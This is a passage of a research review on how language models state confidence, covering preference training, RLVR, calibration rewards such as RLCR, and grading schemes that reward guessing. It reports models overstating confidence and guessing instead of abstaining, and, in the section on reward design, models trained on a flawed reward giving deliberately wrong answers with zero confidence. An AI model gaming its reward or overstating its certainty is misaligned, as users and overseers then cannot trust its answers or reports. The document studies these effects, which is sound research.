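Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested five models on eight question sets and found that the models' stated confidence was much too high. Average ECE ranged from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, and average AUROC from 0.51 to 0.63. On school mathematics, most of the stated confidence levels were between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five.

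The findings are compatible because Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic confidence, which was poorly calibrated in these preference-trained models, while Xiong and colleagues compared it with accuracy. GPT-3.5's results on TruthfulQA support both conclusions. Asking for a percentage reduced ECE from 0.451 to 0.389, which is still a very large error.

The prompts also differed. Much of the improvement in the table comes from asking for several guesses, and Xiong and colleagues saw a similar effect. On five of their question sets, GPT-3.5's average ECE fell from 0.41 when they asked for just an answer and a confidence to 0.18 when they asked for several guesses. Another of their prompts showed the model its answer in a separate chat and asked how likely it was to be right. This gave the most consistent improvement for GPT-4, which fits the ownership bias that later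 research found.

A low ECE didn't always make stated confidence useful. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it got 93.6% of the school mathematics problems right and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its stated confidence couldn't help anyone find the errors. For GPT-3.5 on the same problems, agreement between five attempts separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.93 compared with 0.55.

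Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people talk about confidence, since people also favour high, round numbers. This plausibly explains the multiples of five, but the study didn't test it. Rounding to the nearest 5% does little harm because it moves a figure by at most 2.5 points. The errors are much larger when stated confidence stays above 80% and accuracy is far lower.

The advantage of stated confidence over a model's internal probabilities also depends on the question format. In November 2026, Terranova and colleagues found that token likelihoods were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions, followed by agreement between samples, verbal hedges and, last, stated percentages. But when chat models with eight to twelve billion parameters answered without a list of options, hedges had a slightly lower ECE than the average token probability (0.490 against 0.537).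 Token probabilities in a free answer also depend on how the answer is worded.

### How preference training rewards high figures

Preference training can raise the confidence that models state. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two models before and after this training, one trained with RLHF and the other with DPO. The models rated their confidence in answers to common-sense questions from 0 to 10. Their scores varied before preference training and were mostly high after it.

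The researchers suspected the reward model, which scores replies during RLHF. They took nearly 3,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply marked as better, and added a line stating either high confidence (a random number from 7 to 10) or low confidence (0 to 3). They then checked which reply the reward model scored higher. The table covers two reward models, and its last column shows the Llama 3 model after a correction explained below.

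| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama 3 reward model | Llama 3, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better reply, no confidence attached | 92% | 83% | 82% |
| Chose the better reply when it had low confidence and the worse one had high | 41% | 48% | 69% |
| Chose high over low confidence on the same better reply | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| Chose high over low confidence on the same worse reply | 87% | 94% | 38% |

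The last row is the clearest evidence of bias. The two copies of a bad reply differed only in the confidence score at the end, and the reward models nearly always preferred the copy with the higher score. In the second row, the attached scores made both models choose the worse reply more than half the time. A DPO model, which Leng and colleagues tested as an implicit reward model, was less biased and chose the high-confidence copy about 60% of the time. "Better" here means preferred, not necessarily correct.

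Reward models rarely see explicit confidence scores in training, so they have little opportunity to learn what such a score should mean. Leng and colleagues corrected theirs by training it further on copies of replies with high and low scores attached, using the loss

−log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

where R is the reward and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls when a good reply earns more with high confidence and a bad reply earns more with low confidence. They call RLHF with this reward model PPO-M, after PPO, the algorithm that adjusts the language model.

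Their other method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence line before scoring the reply, and then computes

reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

where r is the score of the reply without its confidence, a is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 2. A reply that scores 3 earns 4 with full confidence and 2 with none, while a reply that scores 1 earns 0 with full confidence and 2 with none.

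Neither method needs the right answers, but both therefore use the reward model's score for a reply as a substitute for correctness. PPO-C's formula is also flawed because the reward is linear in s, so a model gets the most reward by stating 100% whenever it expects an above-average score and 0% otherwise. The Brier-score reward that Hathidara used for agents instead favours stating 70% when the model's actual confidence is 70%.

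Leng and colleagues tested the methods on six question sets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table averages the published ECEs over these 12 tests.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only (starting point) | 0.387 | 0.369 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.355 | 0.369 |
| RLHF with some requests for confidence, uncorrected rewards | 0.403 | 0.373 |
| PPO-M | 0.315 | 0.299 |
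| PPO-C | 0.271 | 0.324 |

The paper says that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but these averages don't show that. Llama's ECE fell, partly because the model became more accurate. The third row is a better test of the proposed cause, because the model stated its confidence during training and the biased reward model scored it. In that row, Llama's ECE rose above its starting point. On school mathematics without written reasoning, this version of Llama was right 10.5% of the time, with an ECE of 0.895 and an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which implies that it stated full confidence in every answer. Mistral's average hardly changed, so the evidence that the language model picks up the reward model's bias is strong for Llama but weak for Mistral.

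Both corrections reduced ECE in both models with little or no loss of accuracy or conversational quality, mainly by lowering confidence in general. AUROC averaged 0.56 in both models before RLHF and 0.56 or 0.57 after either correction, so the confidence figures were hardly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A version of the correction for DPO reduced a Mistral model's average ECE from 0.36 to 0.22 and raised its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.63, although ordinary DPO on the same additional data also reduced ECE, to 0.28.

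### Three exam answers and six newer models

Some recent models state confidence figures that are almost useless for judging individual answers, at least on one unusual task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three short handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match the answers to their writers, a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and state a confidence. Lee chose answers whose style is misleading. The youngest writer's is formal and cautious, and the oldest writer's is a casual remark about hockey tickets.

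The accuracy and confidence in the table come from the version of the task with no background information. The correlations between confidence and correctness cover four versions, some of which included information about where the answers came from or a reminder that people adapt their style to their readers.

| Model | Right | Stated confidence | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
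| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

Only Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the relationship was weak. Three models were more confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence nearly equalled its accuracy, but its stated confidence didn't distinguish correct matches from errors. Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points. When Lee instead asked for a percentage for each possible writer, Fable 5's top choice was right 99% of the time, but it gave the true writer only 59% on average.

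Confidence differed much more between models than within most of them. Over the four versions, the models' averages ranged from 62% to 88%, while the standard deviation within a single model was 5 to 13 points. Lee concludes that stated confidence is a trait of the model rather than a signal about the answer.

This conclusion is too broad for the evidence. The correlations come from about 2,000 matches, but these all involve the same three texts, so the correlations mostly reflect which of three puzzles made a model more confident. If a misleading style both causes errors and makes a model surer of them, we should expect a negative correlation. Lee therefore presents the work as a case study, and notes that no people attempted the task for comparison. By contrast, every model tested on the 10,000 Wikidata problems of Sun and colleagues was right more often when it stated higher confidence.

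A model's average confidence also varies between tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62% here but about 98% on the chart quiz and document searches that Sánchez ran. It is still risky to send low-confidence answers to a human reviewer and trust the rest. On this task, that rule would have sent reviewers the more accurate answers for three of the six models, and only a test on the task itself could have revealed the problem.

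### Ordinary prose

Most users never ask for a percentage, so they have to judge a model's confidence from its wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people do this. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers compared participants' estimates with the models' token likelihoods for the exam questions and with P(True) for the trivia.

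The estimates of participants who read the models' default explanations had a much higher ECE than the models' internal probabilities, and on the exam questions participants mostly erred by trusting the models too much. The internal probabilities had AUROCs of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o, while the participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60. The internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations. In one example, GPT-3.5 simply began "The answer is [A] Velocity" and explained why.

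The choice of questions probably enlarged the calibration gap. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM 2 on 50%. Readers accustomed to more reliable answers would overestimate how often these were right.

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", at three lengths. Participants were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers then kept only the ratings for which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In these ratings, participants' estimates were better calibrated, and participants were better at identifying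 errors. Their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell them the right one.

The way an answer expresses confidence can strongly affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% when it began "I believe it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". A model that chooses these phrases badly can therefore mislead readers even if it doesn't state a percentage.

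*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) proposed a way to test whether a model's wording is faithful, meaning that it matches the model's internal confidence. The method splits a reply into separate claims and compares how decisively each is worded with the model's confidence in it. Researchers estimate that confidence by sampling further replies and counting how many don't contradict the claim. For example, a model might state flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". The hedge is too strong if nine samples in ten agree on 1961, but justified if the samples give many different years.

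*MetaFaith* (2025) tested many models, tasks and prompts and found that how decisively models worded their answers generally matched their internal confidence poorly. Models seem to have trouble choosing a phrase that fits their own uncertainty, though they probably understand what the phrases mean. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), a Llama 4 model that judged hedged sentences consistently gave higher probabilities to stronger phrases such as "almost certain" than to "unlikely".

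Prompting and training can both improve the match between a model's wording and its confidence. The prompting method in *MetaFaith* improved this match by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its replies in 83% of comparisons with replies from a model simply asked to express uncertainty. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes a model on replies whose hedges already fit its sampled answers, and *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) has a model rewrite a finished reply using hedges chosen for a target level of confidence. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), an early attempt to teach GPT-3 to hedge, had modest success. The model's answers were right 74% of the time with a hedge and 83% without one, but when it learned to add expressions of certainty instead, its accuracy was 79% with or without them.

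A model's wording can faithfully reflect its internal confidence and still overstate its accuracy. If a model gives the same answer in nine samples out of ten but such answers are right half the time, "very likely" matches its internal confidence but overstates its accuracy by about 40 percentage points. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often have this problem when they answer directly, so hedging that matched their internal confidence wouldn't be enough to correct their overconfidence.

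Readers also differ in what they take a phrase to mean. In a study by Terranova and colleagues, the ranges English speakers gave for hedged answers averaged 23 points wide. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than English speakers for the least certain phrases in their own languages, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures for the most certain ones. A translated hedge can therefore convey a different level of confidence from the original.

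## Rewards for right answers and for guessing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which developers use to train reasoning models, normally gives 1 for an answer that a checker finds right and 0 for anything else. A reward that counts only correctness favours certainty, because a model earns more by always giving the likelier of two answers than by switching between them. The reward does not depend on people's preference for confident wording, so that preference cannot explain any overconfidence that results.

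### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours certainty

Suppose 100 questions look the same to a model. Answer A is right for 60 of them and answer B for the other 40. If the model says A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest at q = 1. A model that says A 60% of the time has calibrated semantic confidence but earns only 0.52 per question, while one that always says A earns 0.60. After training, every sampled reply says A, so semantic confidence is 100%, accuracy is 60% and the model is overconfident by 40 points. Log loss would have kept q at 0.6.

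Because of this sharpening, someone who reads a single reply gets a right answer 60% of the time instead of 52%, although the model has learned nothing new about the questions. In preference training, a penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the sharpening. Many RLVR recipes leave that penalty out, so nothing in the objective stops q from reaching 1.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that RLVR causes overconfidence by rewarding whole replies. For a given question, the objective is the total probability of all right replies. They state that, without an added term that rewards variety, every best solution puts all the probability on one reply. This is too strong, because the objective allows such a collapse but doesn't require it. If two different replies are both right, a model that gives each half the time earns the same reward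 as one that always gives the first.

A model that is certain of a right answer isn't overconfident, so certainty on training questions doesn't by itself explain overconfidence on new ones. Ma and colleagues reason that a network's scores change gradually as its input changes. A model that is nearly certain of its answer to a training problem will therefore be nearly certain of the same answer to similar problems, even though changing one number can make that answer wrong.

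The training algorithm can add overconfidence of its own. Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes a group of replies to each question. Training then raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, where

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

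In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), models predicted the probability of uncertain events, and their reward was the logarithm of the probability they had given to the actual outcome. Although this reward is proper, GRPO produced highly overconfident models. Two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, produced well-calibrated models with the same reward. The paper attributes the overconfidence to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

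A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, and a group contains one forecast of 70% and one of 80%. If the event happens, the 80% forecast earns 0.134 more than the other; if it doesn't, it earns 0.405 less. On average its reward is lower by

0.4 × 0.405 − 0.6 × 0.134 = 0.082

so training should favour 70%, the more accurate forecast. But dividing by the standard deviation turns every difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The 80% forecast then has an average advantage of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and training favours it. The effect arises because all the forecasts in a group face the same uncertain outcome. It may matter less in mathematics, where each reply is right or wrong on its own.

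### Confidence before and after RLVR

Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained, on mathematics problems. Its average confidence on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. But its accuracy also rose, from 27.5% to 42.5%, and the ECE of its token likelihoods fell from 0.461 to 0.370.

The paper measures overconfidence with a variant of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The variant's average over five tests rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Under the paper's formula, this variant can't be larger than ECE, which was 0.248 after training, so the calculation must have differed from the formula. AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, which is a clearer sign of harm because higher accuracy doesn't explain it.

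Two other groups measured stated confidence before and after RLVR. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on mathematics. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The table includes the stated-confidence results of Ma and colleagues for comparison.

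| Study and test | Right, before | Right, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7% | 63.0% | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Same model, six other question sets | 53.3% | 53.9% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | 56.1% | 72.9% | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Same model, five other question sets | 47.8% | 52.5% | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | 46.4% | 57.4% | 0.44 | 0.37 |
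| Wang and colleagues, mathematics | 59.3% | 64.2% | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Same model, eight other question sets | 45.4% | 43.9% | 0.47 | 0.52 |

ECE fell on the kind of question the models had trained on, where accuracy rose by 5 to 23 points. On other kinds, ECE rose by 4 to 6 points and accuracy changed much less. The HotpotQA model had an ECE equal to its error rate in both of its rows, and an AUROC of 0.50, as it would if it had stated 100% confidence every time.

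All the starting models, including the base model of Damani and colleagues, already stated confidence that was much too high, so RLVR didn't create most of the overconfidence in the table. This is compatible with other studies that found base models well calibrated, because those studies measured token likelihoods or semantic confidence. The table is only an indirect test of the argument about answers A and B, because that argument concerns sampled answers and a correctness-only reward doesn't depend on any percentage the model states.

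### A controlled comparison with supervised fine-tuning

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) by training three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on either 500 common-sense questions or 500 content-moderation decisions. It measured confidence as the probability of the token that gave the final decision. The table shows the published results in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

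| Test | Start: wrong | ECE | SFT: wrong | ECE | RLVR: wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (trained) | 25.0 | 22.6 | 23.7 | 7.4 | 20.2 | 18.7 |
| Elementary science (not trained) | 13.7 | 12.3 | 13.1 | 4.6 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Moderation (trained) | 20.7 | 19.3 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 11.3 |
| Second moderation set (not trained) | 20.2 | 18.9 | 17.0 | 9.0 | 15.4 | 15.3 |

The RLVR models answered correctly about 3 percentage points more often than the SFT models. But their ECE was close to their error rate on every test, as it had been before training, so they were still nearly certain of every answer. SFT reduced ECE by half or more, even on the two kinds of test that the models hadn't trained on.

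The comparison isn't quite fair to RLVR, because only the RLVR models reasoned in writing before they decided. Written reasoning usually settles the answer before the final token. The study confirmed this by sampling 64 replies to each question from the starting models. In between 94.6% and 99.9% of the replies, the decision token had a probability above 0.99. If every reply looks equally certain, RLVR can't favor replies that are less certain.

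In another test, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning that had led to the opposite decision on a different question. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, and again gave it a probability close to 1. An SFT model that answers without reasoning first has nothing to copy a decision from, so its token probability can still reflect uncertainty.

SFT can also improve a model's calibration after reinforcement learning. Xie and colleagues applied it to Qwen3 4B, which its developers had already trained with GRPO, and got the large fall in ECE described earlier. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when the model trained on the original solutions to school mathematics problems, but rose to 94.6% when it trained on its own correct solutions.

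### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

The value of a model's confidence also depends on when someone measures it. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. They trained one with SFT on a larger model's correct solutions and another with GRPO, using a right-or-wrong reward. For the third, they used on-policy distillation, in which the small model writes its own solutions and learns from the probabilities the larger model assigns to each token.

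They measured confidence by how strongly the model's probabilities favoured a few next tokens. Before the reasoning, they checked whether this measure predicted which problems the model would solve. During the reasoning, they used it to stop unpromising attempts early. Afterwards, they kept the most confident 10% of finished solutions and took a vote among those.

| Training | Before: AUROC | During: accuracy on AIME 2024 with all tokens, then 30% | After: accuracy of a full vote, then of the top 10% |
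|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.594 | not tested | 46.2%, 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 18.8%, 26.9% | 59.8%, 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 21.6%, 22.9% | 57.4%, 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8%, 26.5% | 58.5%, 53.5% |

Distillation did best before the reasoning, SFT during it and RLVR after it. Before reasoning, the RLVR model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail, so its confidence predicted success worse than chance. The pre-reasoning measurement uses only the first token of the reply, so it may depend more on how a model tends to open a solution than on the problem.

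These tests show that RLVR doesn't necessarily destroy the information about which finished solutions are right. They measure ranking, so they can't be used to tell which model was most overconfident.

### Rewarding calibration

If the reward causes overconfidence, changing the reward should reduce it. Damani and colleagues had models state a confidence c after each answer, and used the reward

z − (c − z)²

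where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If an answer has a chance p of being right, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then p², which is highest for the most likely answer, so the model also does best by giving that answer. In the example with A and B, answering A with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. Answering A with 100% confidence earns 0.20, and answering B with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

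This reward corrects only stated confidence. A model still gets the most reward by always answering A, so its semantic confidence goes to 100%, as under the ordinary reward. Someone who estimates confidence by repeated sampling could still find the model badly overconfident after RLCR.

On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for ordinary RLVR, and its accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% against 63.0%). On six question sets it hadn't trained on, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for RLVR and 0.40 for the base model. AUROC on those sets rose to 0.68, so RLCR did more than lower every confidence score by the same amount. But the model still sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

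RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before they state their confidence. To test how much this analysis helps, Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model to write one too, and its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement comes from the reward.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues claim that a combined reward like this one creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration. In their derivation, right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones, so a change that makes right answers more common also raises average confidence. If the model is already overconfident, however, calibration requires lower confidence.

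The derivation includes the change in confidence but omits the change in accuracy. Suppose a model's stated confidence averages 90% when it is right and 80% when it is wrong. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong replies to right ones raises average confidence by 0.1 points and accuracy by 1 point, so overconfidence falls by 0.9 points. The conflict does arise in a training method that treats accuracy as fixed when it adjusts confidence, but better accuracy doesn't in itself worsen calibration.

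Experiments disagree on whether RLCR reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues found that when both models had to state their confidence, RLCR was right 32.8% of the time on AIME 2024 and GRPO 40.0%, but the gap across their five tests together was only about one point. Wang and colleagues used the same model and similar training problems, and found RLCR slightly more accurate than ordinary RLVR on mathematics, at 65.3% against 64.2%.

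As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, so that each reward adjusts only its own tokens. The target for the confidence combines whether the reply was right with the share of right replies in its group. Across five mathematics tests, this method had an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128, compared with 57.3% and 0.258 for a version without the separation.

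### From overconfident rewards to underconfident ones

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) arranges rewards by how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. The table shows four of them. The last two columns give the expected reward a model loses by stating 80% or 40% confidence when its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

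| Reward | If right | If wrong | Loss at 80% | Loss at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1 | (2 ln(1 + c) − c) / 0.386 | (ln(1 + c) − c) / 0.386 | 0.030 | 0.035 |
| RLCR | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | c | c + ln(1 − c) | 0.077 | 0.038 |

The last three rewards are all highest when the model states the true probability, but they differ in how much they penalize confidence that is too high or too low. Tan and colleagues trained three small models with eight such rewards. The correctness-only reward generally left models the most overconfident, and overconfidence tended to be lower with rewards closer to the hybrid. The exception was Qwen3 4B on one mathematics set, where many replies had an invalid format. On another mathematics set, Qwen2.5 3B was well calibrated with both RLCR and the hybrid.

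A badly designed reward can teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose. If the reward is only −(c − z)², a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets the highest possible score, and models trained this way were right almost none of the time. Doubling the calibration term in RLCR favors giving up only on questions the model would probably get wrong, because the best expected reward for trying becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. On a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs missing, this reward lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy questions and from 21% to 10% on the hard ones. The model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

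### The limits set by a model's existing habits

The models in the correctness-only row were the most overconfident, even though their reward didn't favour high stated confidence over low. This is probably because they already stated high confidence before training and the reward didn't penalise it.

Wang and colleagues examined these habits in Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and Olmo 3 7B. On mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%, and wrong answers had high figures too. Reinforcement learning can learn only from figures that the model actually produces, and it learns slowly from rare ones. If the model states the figure i with probability πᵢ, and that figure earns an expected reward uᵢ, the pressure to state it more often is

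πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence in 99 of 100 replies and 30% in the other. With the Brier score as the penalty, the training pressure towards 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated each figure half the time, the pressure would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

RLCR only partly overcame this in these experiments. Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.344 to 0.145, but the model still gave only a few different confidence values, all of them high. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was just 9.7% lower. Commercial models have shown the same weak response to difficulty in tests.

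Wang and colleagues then added a round of SFT before RLCR. They took the model's own replies, replaced the stated confidence in each with a target based on how often the model solved that problem and whether that reply was right, and used equal numbers of replies for each target. ECE on mathematics fell further, to 0.086, and accuracy rose slightly. On other subjects, ECE fell from 0.312 to 0.182. Models can therefore learn to state low confidence, but they learn it much better if they are trained on examples of it before the rewards begin.

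### Grading that favours guesses

Ordinary tests have the same flaw as a correctness-only reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that most of them give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. For example, if one model knows 60 answers out of 100 and answers "I don't know" to the rest, it scores 60. A second model that knows the same 60 but guesses the other 40, with a 10% chance of getting each right, would score about 64 while giving about 36 false answers. If developers choose models and training methods by such scores, they will tend to choose the ones that guess.

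A penalty for errors can change this. Let a right answer earn 1, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t). A guess with a chance p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. For a threshold of 50% the penalty is 1, for 75% it is 3 and for 90% it is 9. With a penalty of 3, the guessing model in the example would score 64 − 108 = −44 and the honest one would still score 60.

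This grading is closely related to RLCR. Tan and colleagues show that averaging the scores from such tests over many thresholds gives a reward for stated confidence, if a model that states confidence c is treated as answering every test with a threshold below c. Weighting each threshold t by 2(1 − t) gives exactly RLCR's rewards, 1 − (1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how they would score each question. The models abstained more often when the threshold was higher, but not often enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at 75% means fewer than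 75% of the answers a model gave were right. This is good evidence that models act overconfidently, although it comes from a single set of hard questions.

The argument about grading explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they sound certain. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model could guess and add that it is only 10% sure without changing its score.

### Why a guess rate doesn't measure calibration

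In autumn 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published guess rates for several leading models in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. The guess rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, is how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, among the questions it failed to answer correctly.

| Model | Guess rate |
|---|---|
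| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

These figures show that models differ widely in how readily they abstain, but they don't measure confidence. Suppose a model is certain to answer 50 out of 100 questions correctly and has a 20% chance on each of the others. If it answers all 100, it will get about 60 right and 40 wrong, and its guess rate will be 100%. If it abstains on the 50 uncertain questions, its guess rate will be 0%. Its stated confidence could be perfectly calibrated in both cases, at 100% for the first 50 questions and 20% for the others.

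A model can also have a low guess rate because it is underconfident and abstains on questions it would have got right. A model that rarely guesses on factual questions can still judge poorly on other tasks. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest guess rate of the four, but it made the largest overestimates in the engineering forecasts that Cole and colleagues collected.

### Reasoning models with better calibration

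Training models to reason with RLVR does not always seem to make them more overconfident. In the study by Michael and colleagues, reasoning models were better calibrated than chat models, by a wide margin on LifeEval and by a small one on several other question sets. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less, especially when it reasons. The studies that Damani and colleagues review had mixed results. Some found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining or that deeper reasoning made them more overconfident, while others found that slow thinking and introspection improved calibration.

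Part of the disagreement comes from treating reasoning and the reward that trains it as one thing. Written reasoning can expose a gap or a contradiction before the model gives a confidence figure. In the experiments of Damani and colleagues, an analysis of uncertainty lowered ECE on unfamiliar question sets from 0.46 to 0.39 even for the model trained only for correctness. The reward can therefore harm the same model that reasoning helps, and either effect could be larger.

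Commercial reasoning models also differ from the small models in these experiments in ways that outsiders can't check. Their developers may reward abstention or calibrated confidence as well as correctness. Kalai and colleagues report that two of OpenAI's reasoning models behave very differently on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong on more than three-quarters of them. GPT-5-mini abstains far more often and makes many fewer errors, although its accuracy is slightly lower.

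## Whether the 2017 causes and cure apply to language models

Guo and colleagues linked overconfidence in image classifiers to continuing to train large networks after they have fitted their data, and they removed most of it with a single temperature parameter. That cause mostly doesn't apply to base language models. Most of the overconfidence in chat models seems to have a different cause, but adjusting the temperature still corrects much of it when the answer is a single letter.

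### One pass through the data

The 2017 mechanism starts once a network gets nearly all its training examples right. A language model rarely reaches that point in its initial training, because it is trained on most of its text only once or a few times. Its generalisation gap therefore stays small, and according to Carrell and colleagues, a small gap limits how miscalibrated the model can be.

Text is also harder to fit completely than image labels. A large enough network can learn the right label for every training image, but many words can't be predicted with certainty from the words before them. After "My sister lives in", hundreds of towns are possible. A model can give the right one a probability near 100% only if it has memorised the passage, which usually happens only when the passage is repeated in the training data.

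Carrell and colleagues' comparison of training on fresh and repeated images is still the clearest evidence on how repetition affects calibration. Applying their result to text is an inference, although the good calibration of base models is consistent with it.

Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the contrast to when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of classifiers care about the error rate, so they often continue as the test loss gets worse. This explanation and the one based on single passes usually lead to the same predictions, but they differ for a model that reads the same text many times and stops at its lowest held-out loss. Such a model should be fairly well calibrated if the stopping point explains the contrast.

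### Small fine-tuning sets

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can recreate the 2017 conditions, because developers often pass several times through a few thousand examples. Zhu and colleagues saw calibration worsen after the first pass. Xiao, Hou and colleagues improved calibration with five passes through 3,000 exam questions. When they also trained on the wording of the questions, the Tulu version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 83% of new questions from the same sources correctly, up from 62%. But its ECE was 0.090, compared with 0.024 after training on the answers alone, even though the researchers had added a penalty for miscalibration.

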